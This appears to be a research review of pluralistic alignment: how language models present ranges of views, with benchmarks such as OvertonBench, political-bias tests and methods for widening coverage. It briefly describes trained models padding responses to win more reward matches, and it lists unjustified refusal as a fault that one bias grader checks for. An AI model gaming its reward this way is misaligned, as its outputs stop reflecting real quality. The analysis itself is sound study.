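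One model can still do both jobs if it is prompted differently for each. A survey tool can use its system prompt to request one respondent's answer, while an ordinary chat gets the range. A response can also include how common each view in the range is, for example that about a fifth of Americans would require everyone to vote. Sorensen and colleagues recommend stating the support for each answer, though they note that models in 2024 were poor at it. An adviser's client or an assembly member then learns how views are distributed instead of getting one drawn at random, but a survey pilot still needs individual answers.

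### One best answer where the evidence settles the matter

Critics of pluralism can fairly say that some questions have correct answers. Someone who asks whether the earth is flat needs to hear that it isn't, and a respectful survey of opinion would leave them worse informed. Such surveys also reward whoever has persuaded the most people to believe something false.

Sorensen and colleagues partly allow for this by separating correct answers from reasonable ones. An answer is correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. But agreement among significant parts of the population is enough to make an answer reasonable, so a popular belief that the evidence refutes could qualify. A developer who wants to avoid false balance has to put evidence above popularity on factual matters.

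Most contested questions combine facts and values. Researchers can study whether compulsory voting raises turnout, but no study can establish whether it is right for the state to fine people for not voting. A good response states the evidence on turnout plainly and gives a range of views only on whether the fine is justified.

Stray would include more views than many critics could accept. He thinks a model should present the best arguments for a flat earth to a user who believes in one, in the hope that the arguments for a round earth prove more convincing. He says ignoring the user's view would be disrespectful. This is reasonable if the response also makes clear which side the evidence supports, because otherwise the user may conclude that the question is open.

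### A neutral default that both sides accept

Stray proposes defining political neutrality on controversial questions as maximum equal approval. A response is neutral if the same percentage of people on each side would say it fairly includes their perspective alongside the others, and that percentage is as high as possible. People can approve of a response in this sense without liking it or agreeing with it.

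In practice, a developer would generate many responses to a question, ask people on each side whether each response fairly includes their view, and choose the one with the highest equal approval. With enough data, a second model could predict the approvals, much as a reward model predicts raters' choices, and developers could use its predictions in training. Stray presents the idea as a way to quantify Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view.

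The requirement of equality needs care. Suppose that supporters and opponents of compulsory voting approve of three responses at these rates.

| Response | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 30% |
| B | 55% | 55% |
| C | 70% | 60% |

Strict equality selects B, although both sides prefer C. Stray also describes the goal as the highest approval that all sides can reach at once, which points to C. Maximising the approval of the less satisfied side would avoid this problem and preserve the proposal's intent.

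The definition is attractive because it gives developers something to measure. Stray thinks "objective" doesn't do this, because a response can mislead using only true statements, for instance by leaving out key facts or choosing convenient examples. The definition also gives each side the same weight whatever its size, so the fifth of Americans who would make voting compulsory count as much as the majority. Stray bases this on the equal dignity of the people who hold the views, and does not claim that the views are equally good.

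This approach is still a proposal. Stray used a small Llama model to generate three responses to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. He judged that the one that gave arguments for and against was probably the right default, but he did not survey anyone. He thinks only 20% of each side might approve of an answer to such a question, because people with strong views tend to see even careful coverage as biased. Someone also has to decide which sides count, and he thinks three to five groups may be the practical limit.

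Approval also doesn't show that a response is true. Stray argues that people who value accuracy would withhold approval from a response with missing evidence or bad logic, but this catches only the errors that at least one side notices. Maximum equal approval is a good default for the part of a question that depends on values, but the factual part needs separate checking.

### Personalisation and the fear of echo chambers

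A neutral default can also seem like an imposition. People already choose newspapers and advisers that share their outlook, and a devout user planning a funeral doesn't need a survey of beliefs about death. On this view, each person should get a model that fits their values, and competition between models will provide diversity of views. Stray mentions Grok as an explicit attempt to offer a different outlook.

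The fear is that each user will then hear only agreement. Stray argues that developers can do better than sending people into "congenial filter bubbles". He also doubts that anyone can define the right stance for a product on every issue in every country. He gives the example of Emillie de Keulenaar's research on Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenia and Azerbaijan have both claimed. A model's answer about which country the region belonged to depended on whether the question was in Armenian or Azerbaijani.

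In that example, a model adapts to users who never asked it to. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also found that models moved towards the politics in a user's biography without being asked. Neither shows that personalised chatbots make people's opinions narrower or more extreme, so the size of the danger is uncertain.

Much of the disagreement disappears if a model adapts to the values users state and the tasks they set, but does not infer their politics and adjust its default answers to match. A devout user could ask for a religious answer and get one, but if they asked whether voting should be compulsory, they would get the same range of views as everyone else.

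### Values that cannot be traded off

A more philosophical objection comes from Berlin's value pluralism, the view that conflicting moral values can each be valid without any universal ranking among them. If Berlin is right, there is no single correct way to weigh personal freedom against civic duty. Training with a single reward score still imposes a weighting, because it rates every response on the same scale, whatever values the response reflects. Matching a population's mix of views does not solve the problem, because the mix reflects how many people hold each view, not how much the values matter.

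Overton pluralism handles this objection well because a response can set out both values without weighing them. Sorensen and colleagues similarly suggest a way to evaluate models without an exchange rate between objectives. They measure each objective separately and count a new model as a Pareto improvement only if it does better on at least one objective and worse on none.

However, many real choices involve some loss. In the study by Ali and colleagues, 20.8% of the responses that participants rated as emotionally aware were also rated as toxic. A developer who has to encourage or discourage such responses must weigh one quality against the other. The objection is therefore strong against any claim that a score has found the correct balance. Developers still have to decide, but the objection is a reason to publish the weights they chose and to let users change them where that is safe.

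### Who decides which views are in bounds

Every kind of pluralism gives someone the power to exclude views. Someone must set the threshold for a reasonable answer in Overton pluralism, list the perspectives that users may request in steerable pluralism, and choose the reference population in distributional pluralism. Critics can argue that the word "pluralistic" makes this power harder to see, and Wang and Göksel make a similar argument about "alignment".

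Sorensen and colleagues accept that these choices can be subjective or arbitrary. The best available reply is that developers can publish the choices and share them with others. Ali and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that the central problem is to find fair processes for deciding whose values count.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the company's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI reported that people largely agreed with the document, and it changed some rules where they did not. This was limited to consultation, since OpenAI kept the final decision. A survey of that size also provides little information about small minorities, because a group that makes up 1% of the sample has only about ten members.

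### What developers' published rules require

OpenAI's rules combine a neutral default with steerability. In February 2025, OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* announced a version committed to exploring and debating ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI said this version encourages models to answer politically sensitive questions thoughtfully, without promoting an agenda. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), lists the rules by level of authority. By default, the model should assume an objective point of view and present perspectives from any point on a spectrum of opinion. Both are user-level rules, so users can change them.

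The latest revision described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), dated 18 August 2026, clarifies how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which bears on loaded questions about compulsory voting. The notes mention no change to the defaults for contested questions, though they refer to small edits without listing them. They give the order of authority as root, system, developer, user and guideline, so a business that builds on the model ranks above its users and can change a user-level default.

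In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI defends this chain of command by appealing to human autonomy and intellectual freedom, which is close to the argument from customisation. Neither of the two rules on perspectives requires the model to match a population, and that omission is sensible for a general assistant. Stray's criticism applies to the word "objective", because two accurate responses can favour different sides and a developer cannot tell from the word alone which to prefer.

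Anthropic's evaluation of political even-handedness uses a different standard. It pairs opposing requests, so it mainly tests whether steerable pluralism works equally well in both directions. A model could pass by writing equally good essays for and against compulsory voting, whatever it says when the user doesn't name a side. Its default answers would need a separate test, and people from both sides could judge the results, as Stray proposes.

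Published rules don't reliably predict what a model does. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models against the guidelines that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish. It focused on whether each company's models follow that company's own guidelines, with another of the company's models as the judge, and found significant and consistent departures. Anyone choosing a model for advice or public deliberation should test it on the contested questions its users are likely to ask.

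## Setting the range of reasonable answers and measuring how much of it a response covers

A developer who wants default answers to contain every reasonable view must identify those views for each question and then check whether a response includes them. Sorensen and colleagues outlined a procedure in 2024: collect answers from people, group them into viewpoints, discard the unreasonable ones, and compare the rest with the model's response. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, carried out most of these steps with 1,208 people in the United States. Their benchmark, OvertonBench, illustrates how much the result depends on the choices made in carrying out the steps.

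### Collecting answers

The most direct way to set the range of reasonable answers is to ask a sample of the public open questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited people online to match the US population on age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Each person wrote short answers to three questions from a pool of 60. Fifteen were about political topics such as gun control and tariffs. The other 45 came from the PRISM dataset and were about everyday values, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age.

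This works out at about 60 people per question. A view that 5% of the population holds has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among 60 people, but a view that 1% holds has only a 45% chance. Raising that to 95% would take about 300 people per question. The range also depends on the population sampled. A US survey on compulsory voting would include few people who have lived under it.

Debate sites and review sites are cheaper because people have already written their opinions there. But they attract people who enjoy arguing or reviewing, and debate sites usually sort arguments into for and against, which leaves little room for a compromise such as compulsory registration. A developer could also ask a language model to list the views, but a model that has stopped giving a view may leave it off the list.

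### Grouping answers into viewpoints

Many of the 60 answers will be variants of each other. One way to group them is to convert each answer into a vector that represents its meaning and put nearby vectors together. But answers about the same subject tend to have nearby vectors whether or not they agree, so "A fine is a small price for a stronger mandate" and "A stronger mandate isn't worth a fine" could easily end up as one viewpoint. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (Majer, Šnajder and Tutek, 2026) grouped sentences from book reviews this way, and one group contained both "Read this book before you die" and a complaint from someone who couldn't see why the book was on so many must-read lists.

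Poole-Dayan and colleagues grouped people by their votes instead. Each participant marked at least ten statements by other people as agree, disagree or neutral, and an algorithm adapted from Polis, a system for online deliberation, grouped people who voted alike. This works even when opposed statements have similar wording, because a supporter of compulsory voting will reject an opponent's statement however it is phrased. People approved of 85% of the statements from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. That difference somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the algorithm used the same votes to form the groups.

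Grouping people by their votes on statements can merge distinct viewpoints. A libertarian and someone who fears uninformed voters might approve of the same statements against compulsory voting, and so count as one viewpoint despite having different reasons. The algorithm can also split people too finely. Its settings allowed groups of one, and it found an average of 9.6 viewpoints per political question. For a question about firing government workers, it found 19 among about 60 people.

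### Deciding which viewpoints are reasonable

The simplest filter drops every view held by less than a set share of people, such as 5%. If a religious group that refuses to vote on principle makes up 1% of the population, this filter would exclude its objection to compulsory voting, even though the law would affect its members more than most people. A threshold low enough to include their objection would also let in jokes, misreadings of the question and conspiracy theories.

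Sorensen and colleagues suggest that developers could also poll people on whether an answer is reasonable. This could keep a view in the range if few people hold it but many respect it. On bitterly divided questions, it could instead exclude views if each side calls the other's unreasonable.

Experts can reject a popular answer that the evidence contradicts, but Sorensen and colleagues warn that relying on experts may be difficult to scale. A panel could review 60 benchmark questions, but not everything that users ask a chatbot. Expertise also doesn't settle the part of a question that depends on values. Another option is to list the unreasonable answers and check that responses avoid them, which is practical when a topic has a few well-known falsehoods.

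Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted every group that came out of the voting as part of the Overton window, including groups of one person.

### False balance

False balance means presenting a question as open when the evidence is heavily on one side. For example, large studies have looked for a link between the measles vaccine and autism and found none. Suppose that 15% of the people surveyed believe in the link anyway. Under a 5% threshold, their answer falls within the window. A response that gives both sides equal space then covers both viewpoints and scores higher than one that reports only the scientific finding.

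As a remedy, Sorensen and colleagues propose stating the support or the certainty behind each answer. A response to the vaccine question needs to include the certainty: "Some parents believe that the vaccine causes autism, but large studies have found no link." If it gave only the support, readers would learn that the belief is fairly common but not that it is wrong. Support is more useful for the value judgement in compulsory voting.

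This improves the response but may not raise its score. If believers in the link judge whether a response represents them, they will probably rate one poorly if it mentions their belief to refute it. An honest response would then score no better than one that ignored the belief. The developer has to remove refuted answers from the range of reasonable answers before scoring any responses.

OvertonBench largely avoids the problem through its choice of questions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues looked for disagreements about values and excluded political questions on which nearly everyone in a pilot study agreed. Their scores therefore don't show how models handle questions where the evidence strongly favors one side.

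### Finding the viewpoints in a response

Once the range of reasonable answers is set, the next step is to identify which viewpoints a response contains. An entailment model, which judges whether one text implies another, can compare the response with each viewpoint in turn, as can a general language model. Both have to recognise an opinion in unfamiliar wording, which is difficult.

Nie, Omoomi and colleagues built a benchmark for this kind of reading in *PERSPECTRA* (2026). They took 762 opinions on 100 topics from Kialo, a site where users set out arguments for and against a claim. They had GPT-4o write five versions of each opinion, each about 100 words long, in the style of related Reddit comments. Because they knew which opinion each passage came from, they could mark answers automatically. They tested twelve models and compared them with people.

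| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Count the distinct opinions in a mixed text | 36% | 44% |
| Match a passage to the opinion it came from | 85% | 91% |
| Decide whether a mixed text is mostly for or against | 76% | 86% |

Models that miscounted usually counted too many opinions. All twelve models failed on 47 of the counting texts, and 71.5% of their answers to these were too high, possibly because they mistook differences in style for differences in opinion. An evaluator that makes this mistake would overestimate the range of opinions in a repetitive response. However, people got the exact count less than half the time, and GPT-4o-mini's average error was slightly smaller than theirs, so some of the difficulty must come from deciding what counts as a distinct opinion.

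In the matching task, models mostly confused similar arguments on the same side of a debate, such as the claims that trophy hunting pays for conservation and that it benefits local communities. They seldom confused the two sides. In the last task, 20 of the 34 texts that every model got wrong had passages that opened by conceding a point to the other side. This is worrying for measuring coverage, because balanced responses contain many concessions.

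None of the twelve models is current, and newer ones may score higher. PERSPECTRA tests only how well a model understands other people's arguments, so a model could get every item right and still argue against compulsory voting every time someone asks about it.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues asked the people who held the views instead of using automatic extraction. Each participant read eight models' responses to the same question and rated how far each one represented their perspective, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). A viewpoint counted as covered if its group's average rating was at least 4.

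Using an average makes the test stricter than the researchers' definition, which requires only that a majority of the people with a viewpoint feel represented. If five people give ratings of 5, 5, 5, 1 and 1, most feel fully represented, but the average is 3.4 and the viewpoint counts as missing. The rating also doesn't separate inclusion from agreement, so an opponent of compulsory voting might give a 5 to a response that argues only against it. Stray's question, whether a response fairly includes a person's view alongside the others, would guard against that better.

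### Scoring coverage

For a question *x* with Overton window *W*(*x*), the coverage of a response is

coverage = (number of viewpoints in *W*(*x*) that the response covers) / (number of viewpoints in *W*(*x*))

The OvertonScore is a model's average coverage over all the questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

Suppose that four viewpoints are held by 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% of people, and a response covers the first two. Its unweighted coverage is 2/4 = 0.5, and its coverage weighted by the share of people holding each viewpoint is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8.

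The unweighted score depends heavily on the grouping step. If the algorithm had split the smallest viewpoint into five groups of 1% each, the same response would cover two viewpoints out of eight and score 0.25, while its weighted score would still be 0.8. The weighted score, however, drops only a little when a response omits a minority. Weighted by US public opinion, a response that satisfied only the opponents of compulsory voting would score about 0.78. Anyone looking for viewpoint suppression should report both scores and the size of each missing group.

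Neither version penalises a response for including unreasonable views. Sorensen and colleagues also mention precision, which can reveal false balance because it measures the share of a response's views that belong to the window. If the response in the example added one unreasonable view, its coverage would stay at 0.5 but its precision would fall from 1 to 0.67.

### What eight models covered

These are the scores from OvertonBench, adjusted for differences between questions.

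| Model | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.397 | 0.519 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.350 | 0.429 |

All eight models had unweighted scores above 0.169, the score for covering exactly one viewpoint per question. But only DeepSeek V3 had a weighted score above 0.524, the score for covering only the largest viewpoint on each question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that ratings vary more within large groups, which makes an average of 4 harder to reach.

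Small groups can distort the results in the other direction. On a question about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet covered four of the eight viewpoints and scored 0.5, but only four people, 6.8% of the participants, held those viewpoints, one person for each. On climate policy, o4-mini and Llama 4 Maverick each covered one of four viewpoints and got the same unweighted score, although 80% of participants held the view that o4-mini covered and 5% held the one that Maverick covered.

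Other models included much of what one model left out. If a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the scores rise to 0.69 unweighted and 0.77 weighted. It is less clear how much of the remaining gap is a fault in the models. Although the theoretical maximum is 1.0, the researchers did not show that any single response could satisfy 16 or 19 groups at once.

The ranking means little, because only Gemma's unweighted score differs significantly from the average and the order changes with the subject. o4-mini came first on the political questions and second to last on the other questions, while DeepSeek V3 came last on the political questions and first on the others. Developers should therefore measure coverage on the topics their users will ask about.

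Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared coverage on the political questions with earlier ratings of political slant. Models with better coverage tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, this could easily be chance, but they plausibly suggest that a vague centrist answer may seem unbiased while representing very few people's views.

### Whether a model can replace the raters

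Recruiting over a thousand people for every new model is slow and expensive, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a substitute. They gave it a participant's written answer and ratings of other models' responses, and it predicted the participant's rating of one more response. Its average error was 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for averaging the participant's other ratings.

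The researchers report a rank correlation of 0.88 between the automated and human scores. To calculate it, they replaced one model's human ratings with predictions, kept the human ratings for the other seven, and repeated this for each model in turn. When all eight models are ranked by their predicted scores instead, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which people ranked seventh and the automated judge ranked first. Without it, the correlation is 0.68. The check covered only the 15 political questions.

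Poole-Dayan and colleagues recommend using the judge as a first filter, then running a human study of the finalists. A developer should still keep a generous number of candidates after filtering, because the judge's top two included only one of the two models that people rated highest. People haven't rated the newer models, so the judge's scores for them, such as 0.35 for Grok 4 and 0.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, deserve little weight. The judge also requires ratings from real participants, so it can't be used in this form on a question that nobody has surveyed.

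### Coverage across many responses

Majer and colleagues compare a large set of model outputs with a large set of human texts, so they need no raters. For each of 100 books, they took 1,000 Goodreads reviews and grouped the sentences into "aspects", such as a remark about how long the author takes to write. They then grouped whole reviews by their mix of aspects into five "perspectives". They had five models write reviews of the same books and counted how many aspects and perspectives appeared at least once.

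One Gemini 2.5 model, told to write as a different person each time, covered 97.9% of the aspects but only 33.8% of the perspectives. Across all models and prompts, coverage of perspectives ranged from 28.5% to 51.6%, compared with 97.6% for held-out human reviews. The Gemini model mentioned nearly every aspect that people mention, but combined those aspects in much the same way each time. A checklist of aspects would not detect that similarity. GPT-4.1 mini also missed many aspects, covering at most 65.5% under any prompt.

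However, the perspectives are rather crude. A group of sentences can mix praise with complaint, so two reviews with opposite verdicts can have the same profile. Majer and colleagues treat aspect coverage as a measure of Overton pluralism, but it counts anything that appears anywhere in the whole set. A model could score 100% without ever giving two views in one review, so a high score doesn't guarantee that any individual reader sees the range.

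### Developers' tests of political even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in the autumn of 2025. Fortune reported that Anthropic announced its test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Both tests mainly cover US politics and use a language model as the grader.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic has five questions, ranging from an emotionally charged liberal wording to an equally charged conservative one. The grader checks responses for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Uneven coverage was among the three most common faults. The models did well on neutral questions and worse on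 charged ones, and charged liberal wording had the largest effect. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models.

OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in a thousand were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

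The paired-request test described earlier, from Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), uses 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, including requests for essays, stories and jokes. Besides even-handedness, it measures how often responses acknowledge the opposing side. Claude Opus 4.1 did so in 46% of its responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 35% and Llama 4 in 31%. This measure is the closest the test comes to coverage, but it is limited to two sides. A higher figure also isn't always better, because someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want the other side in it.

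Claude ran with its usual system prompt, which includes instructions to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one, so the companies' models were not tested under quite the same conditions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading. GPT-5 agreed with it on even-handedness 92% of the time, more than the 85% agreement Anthropic found among human graders in a similar test. Agreement between graders doesn't show that they are right, though. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* notes that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

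Anthropic has continued this testing in 2026. In its safety report on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes the model as substantially more likely than Opus 4.7 to acknowledge opposing perspectives in political discussions. Anthropic also lists separate evaluations of political even-handedness and election integrity.

The tests detect such different faults that a good result on one doesn't reliably predict good results on the others. The table shows which test would be most likely to catch each fault in a model that answers questions about compulsory voting.

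| Fault | Test most likely to catch it |
|---|---|
| Gives the two main sides but never the compromise | OvertonBench, if people in the sample hold the compromise view |
| Writes a stronger essay for one side than for the other | Anthropic's paired requests |
| Becomes one-sided when the user is angry | OpenAI's charged questions |
| Mentions every point but combines them the same way each time | The comparison by Majer and colleagues |
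| Mistakes a concession for the author's own position | PERSPECTRA |
| Treats a refuted claim about turnout as an open question | None of them directly |

To catch the last fault, a developer would need to collect a separate set of factual questions for which experts have marked the refuted answers, and score precision as well as coverage.

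## Getting a model to present the range

Once developers know which views a response leaves out, they can try to restore them with methods ranging from an extra sentence in the prompt to a new round of training. Instruction-tuned models already tend to mention both sides of a question, but it is harder to get them to present a third or fourth position with the reasons behind each.

### Asking for every reasonable view

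The easiest method is to ask the model for a range of views. *Modular Pluralism* (Feng, Sorensen and colleagues, 2024) tried adding the sentence "Make sure your response reflects diverse values and perspectives." This brought no consistent improvement, and models often fell back on a rigid template of "on one hand", "on the other" and "therefore".

Later results were somewhat better. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of health questions, compared responses with lists of relevant values, such as autonomy or the duty to protect others. A prompt for pluralism raised coverage in seven of eight instruction-tuned models, and the average rose from 26% to 30%. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) used a similar measure and found that a prompt raised Qwen3-8B's score from 21 to 27 out of 100.

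The wording of that last prompt probably held the score down. It asked for historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, which are subjects, not positions. A model can discuss the history and economics of compulsory voting without giving anybody's reason for opposing it. A better prompt would have the model work in steps:

1. List the positions people hold on the question, including compromises and the positions of small groups.
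2. Merge positions that differ only in wording, and drop any that the evidence refutes.
3. Give the best reason for each position, in terms its supporters would accept.
4. Write the response from this list, keeping disputes about facts separate from disputes about values.

The main weakness of prompting is that the model writes the list of views itself, and readers can't tell from the response which ones it left out.

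### Drawing many answers and merging them

A developer can also ask the same question many times in separate conversations, group the answers by position, and have a model write one response that covers every position. This takes one model call per answer, plus the merging, and it works only if the missing views appear among the answers. If post-training has reduced a view to 0.4% of answers, it has only a 33% chance of appearing at least once in a hundred answers.

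*PRISM* (2026), a sampling paper unrelated to the opinion dataset of the same name, reports that post-trained models keep producing the same few outputs when sampled repeatedly. String Seed of Thought, a prompting method listed in *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), uses random strings to introduce variation.

Verbalized sampling, a technique from 2025, gets several answers from a single call. A developer prompts the model for, say, five answers and the probability of each, and a program picks one according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it as a way around "typicality bias", human annotators' tendency to prefer familiar text, a bias that makes a model's single answers converge. To present a range of views, the developer would keep all five answers and merge them. The probabilities are the model's own estimates, so the response should not present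 them as poll results.

Asking for probabilities may add little to asking for every answer. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two on a set of simple questions, allowing up to 100 answers to each. GPT-4o reached 93% coverage with the plain request and 78% with the original verbalized-sampling prompt, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 92% and 89%. Most of GPT-4o's shortfall seems to come from placing the instructions in the system prompt, because the plain request reached only 76% when placed there. These results may not hold for opinions, but the plain request is the better one to try first.

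### Community models that comment first

Sampling a model more times is unlikely to recover a view that it has almost entirely lost. Modular Pluralism, the system that Feng and colleagues propose, instead uses other models to produce a range of views.

1. The developer fine-tunes several copies of a small model, each on the writing of one community. Feng and colleagues trained six copies of Mistral-7B on left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning news and social media.
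2. Each community model writes a comment on the user's question.
3. The main model receives the question and all the comments, and writes a single response.

The main model can be a commercial one whose parameters the developer cannot change. If the developer later finds that a community is missing, they can add a model for it without retraining the others. But Wu and Bodhwani point out that a modular system cannot recover a perspective that none of its components has. For example, six models trained on political media might all omit the objection of a religious group that refuses to vote.

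On its two main test models, the system covered 27.8% and 50.3% more values than the best alternative. Five human annotators and GPT-4 also compared its responses with those from a plain prompt, and more often chose the system's as more pluralistic. Its win rate was 16.5% higher with one kind of judge and 45.8% higher with the other, but Feng and colleagues list the two figures in an inconsistent order, so it isn't clear which came from the human annotators.

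Shetty and colleagues got the opposite result on health. They used the same community models and the same kind of automatic test on 1,649 situations, such as refusing a vaccination, each with about seven values. The table shows the percentage of values that eight instruction-tuned models covered.

| Main model | No special prompt | Prompt for pluralism | Modular Pluralism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 |
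| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 20.8 | 23.7 | 18.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.3 | 29.4 | 25.1 |
| ChatGPT | 26.7 | 32.2 | 18.1 |

The prompt beat Modular Pluralism in all eight comparisons using post-trained versions, and in seven of them Modular Pluralism did worse than no special prompt. The prompt won only six of the eight comparisons using versions without post-training, although the paper describes the prompt's advantage as holding throughout.

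Length explains part of the gap. The test checks a response sentence by sentence, so each extra sentence is another chance to match a value. Responses to the prompt averaged about 13 sentences, compared with 8.5 for Modular Pluralism. Dividing coverage by length gives 2.3 percentage points per sentence for the prompt and 2.4 for Modular Pluralism. This correction is crude, because later sentences tend to repeat earlier ones, but it suggests that Modular Pluralism's responses were shorter but covered about as much per sentence.

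The main model also leaves out much of what the community models supply. Together, the six comments covered 48% of the values, while the final responses covered 15% to 25%. Shetty and colleagues think the main model favours some comments because of their position in the prompt. The instruction may also contribute, since Feng and colleagues asked the main model to comment "with the help of" the passages, which doesn't require it to include every view. In one response about donating a kidney, the summary contained only advice to consult a professional and consider all the factors.

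The specialised training also didn't help much on health questions. When Shetty and colleagues replaced the six community models with six copies of Mistral-7B without that training, each playing a health-related role, the comments covered 44% of the values. With ten copies, they covered 49%. There was little reason to expect training on political media to help with questions about kidney donation, so this is weak evidence against community models trained on suitable material.

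These results are a good reason to test any elaborate system against a plain prompt, keeping the responses the same length. However, *Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (2025), which proposes a later role-based system, lists Modular Pluralism among its baselines but does not include a prompt for pluralism. A developer who already has community models should check which views remain in the summary before adding more models, and could ask the main model to account for each comment in turn.

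### Training a model to cover more views

Fu and colleagues moved the extra work into training, so that one small model can give the range of views in a single call. They started from a dataset in which a language model had written perspectives on everyday situations and people had reviewed them. After removing near-duplicates and adding perspectives where there were too few, they had 30,781 situations with at least five perspectives each.

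Training had two stages. Supervised fine-tuning on 16,000 examples taught the model to write a list of perspectives followed by a summary for the reader. In the reinforcement learning stage, the model wrote a group of responses to each prompt, and training made the responses that scored above the group's average more likely. A score had three parts:

- Coverage, worth up to 1.5, depends on the share of the reference perspectives that the list matches. A similarity model does the matching, and each item in the list can match only one reference.
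- Uniqueness, worth up to 0.3, depends on the share of items in the list that are distinct from each other.
- Format, worth up to 0.2, rewards the required layout and loses 0.2 if lines repeat.

Suppose there are five reference views on compulsory voting. A well-formatted list of five distinct views that matches three of them scores 1.7, made up of 1.2 for the matches, 0.3 for uniqueness and 0.2 for format. If the model adds a sixth line that rewords one of the others, the uniqueness reward falls to 0.2 and the penalty cancels the format reward, so the score drops to 1.4.

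A list that matches four of the five views scores 2.0, the maximum, because the coverage reward stops rising at 80%. The model therefore earns nothing more for including the remaining view, which may well be the hardest for it to produce. A developer who cares about minority views should remove this ceiling or give rare views extra weight.

The reward for uniqueness limits padding. When Fu and colleagues removed it, coverage hardly changed, but the responses kept getting longer because more text meant more chances of a match. But giving uniqueness as much weight as coverage lowered the coverage score on questions with five perspectives from 54.6 to 43.7.

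The table compares the trained models with models that were only prompted to give several viewpoints. The first score is the average probability, out of 100, that a response expresses each reference perspective. The second is an automated version of the OvertonBench score.

| Model | Own test set: prompted | Own test set: trained | OvertonBench: prompted | OvertonBench: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
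| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1 | 43.9 | 0.295 | 0.342 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27.2 | 46.7 | 0.326 | 0.359 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.2 | 45.6 | 0.394 | 0.424 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 | 47.2 | 0.337 | 0.428 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.2 | – | 0.441 | – |

Modular Pluralism, with Qwen3-14B as its main model, scored 39.2 and 0.389. Fu and colleagues did not test Qwen3-14B with a prompt alone, so their results cannot show whether the community models helped.

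The gains were much larger on the researchers' own test set (72% to 115%) than on OvertonBench (8% to 27%). The test items came from the same dataset as the training examples, so the models had learned the dataset's style of answer as well as a wider range of views. A sample response about playing video games when there is no work to do shows this style. It lists ten perspectives, including autonomy, the right to leisure and the right to privacy, all of which amount to saying that people may spend their free time as they like. The reward for uniqueness did not prevent this overlap.

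The OvertonBench gains are better evidence that the training generalizes, because those questions and opinions come from a different source. But prompted GPT-5.4 beat every trained model there, so a developer with access to a strong model may not need special training. The trained models make more sense when cost or privacy rules out a large model. Their summaries were also fairly short, at 314 to 349 tokens for three of them, compared with 784 for Modular Pluralism, though the count excludes the list of perspectives that the model still has to generate.

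Fu and colleagues varied the style of the request and found that the scores stayed stable, but all the styles they describe invite a broad answer. Anyone who trains a model this way should also check that it can still write a one-sided essay on request and give a direct answer to a settled factual question.

### Whether readers want many-sided answers

The human judges in these studies mostly chose which of two responses reflected more perspectives, so their choices don't show which response they would have wanted if they had asked the question themselves. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 rate qualities such as helpfulness and clarity. Their trained Qwen3-8B scored 4.73 out of 5 and the prompted version 4.37, but a language model's ratings are weak evidence about what people want to read.

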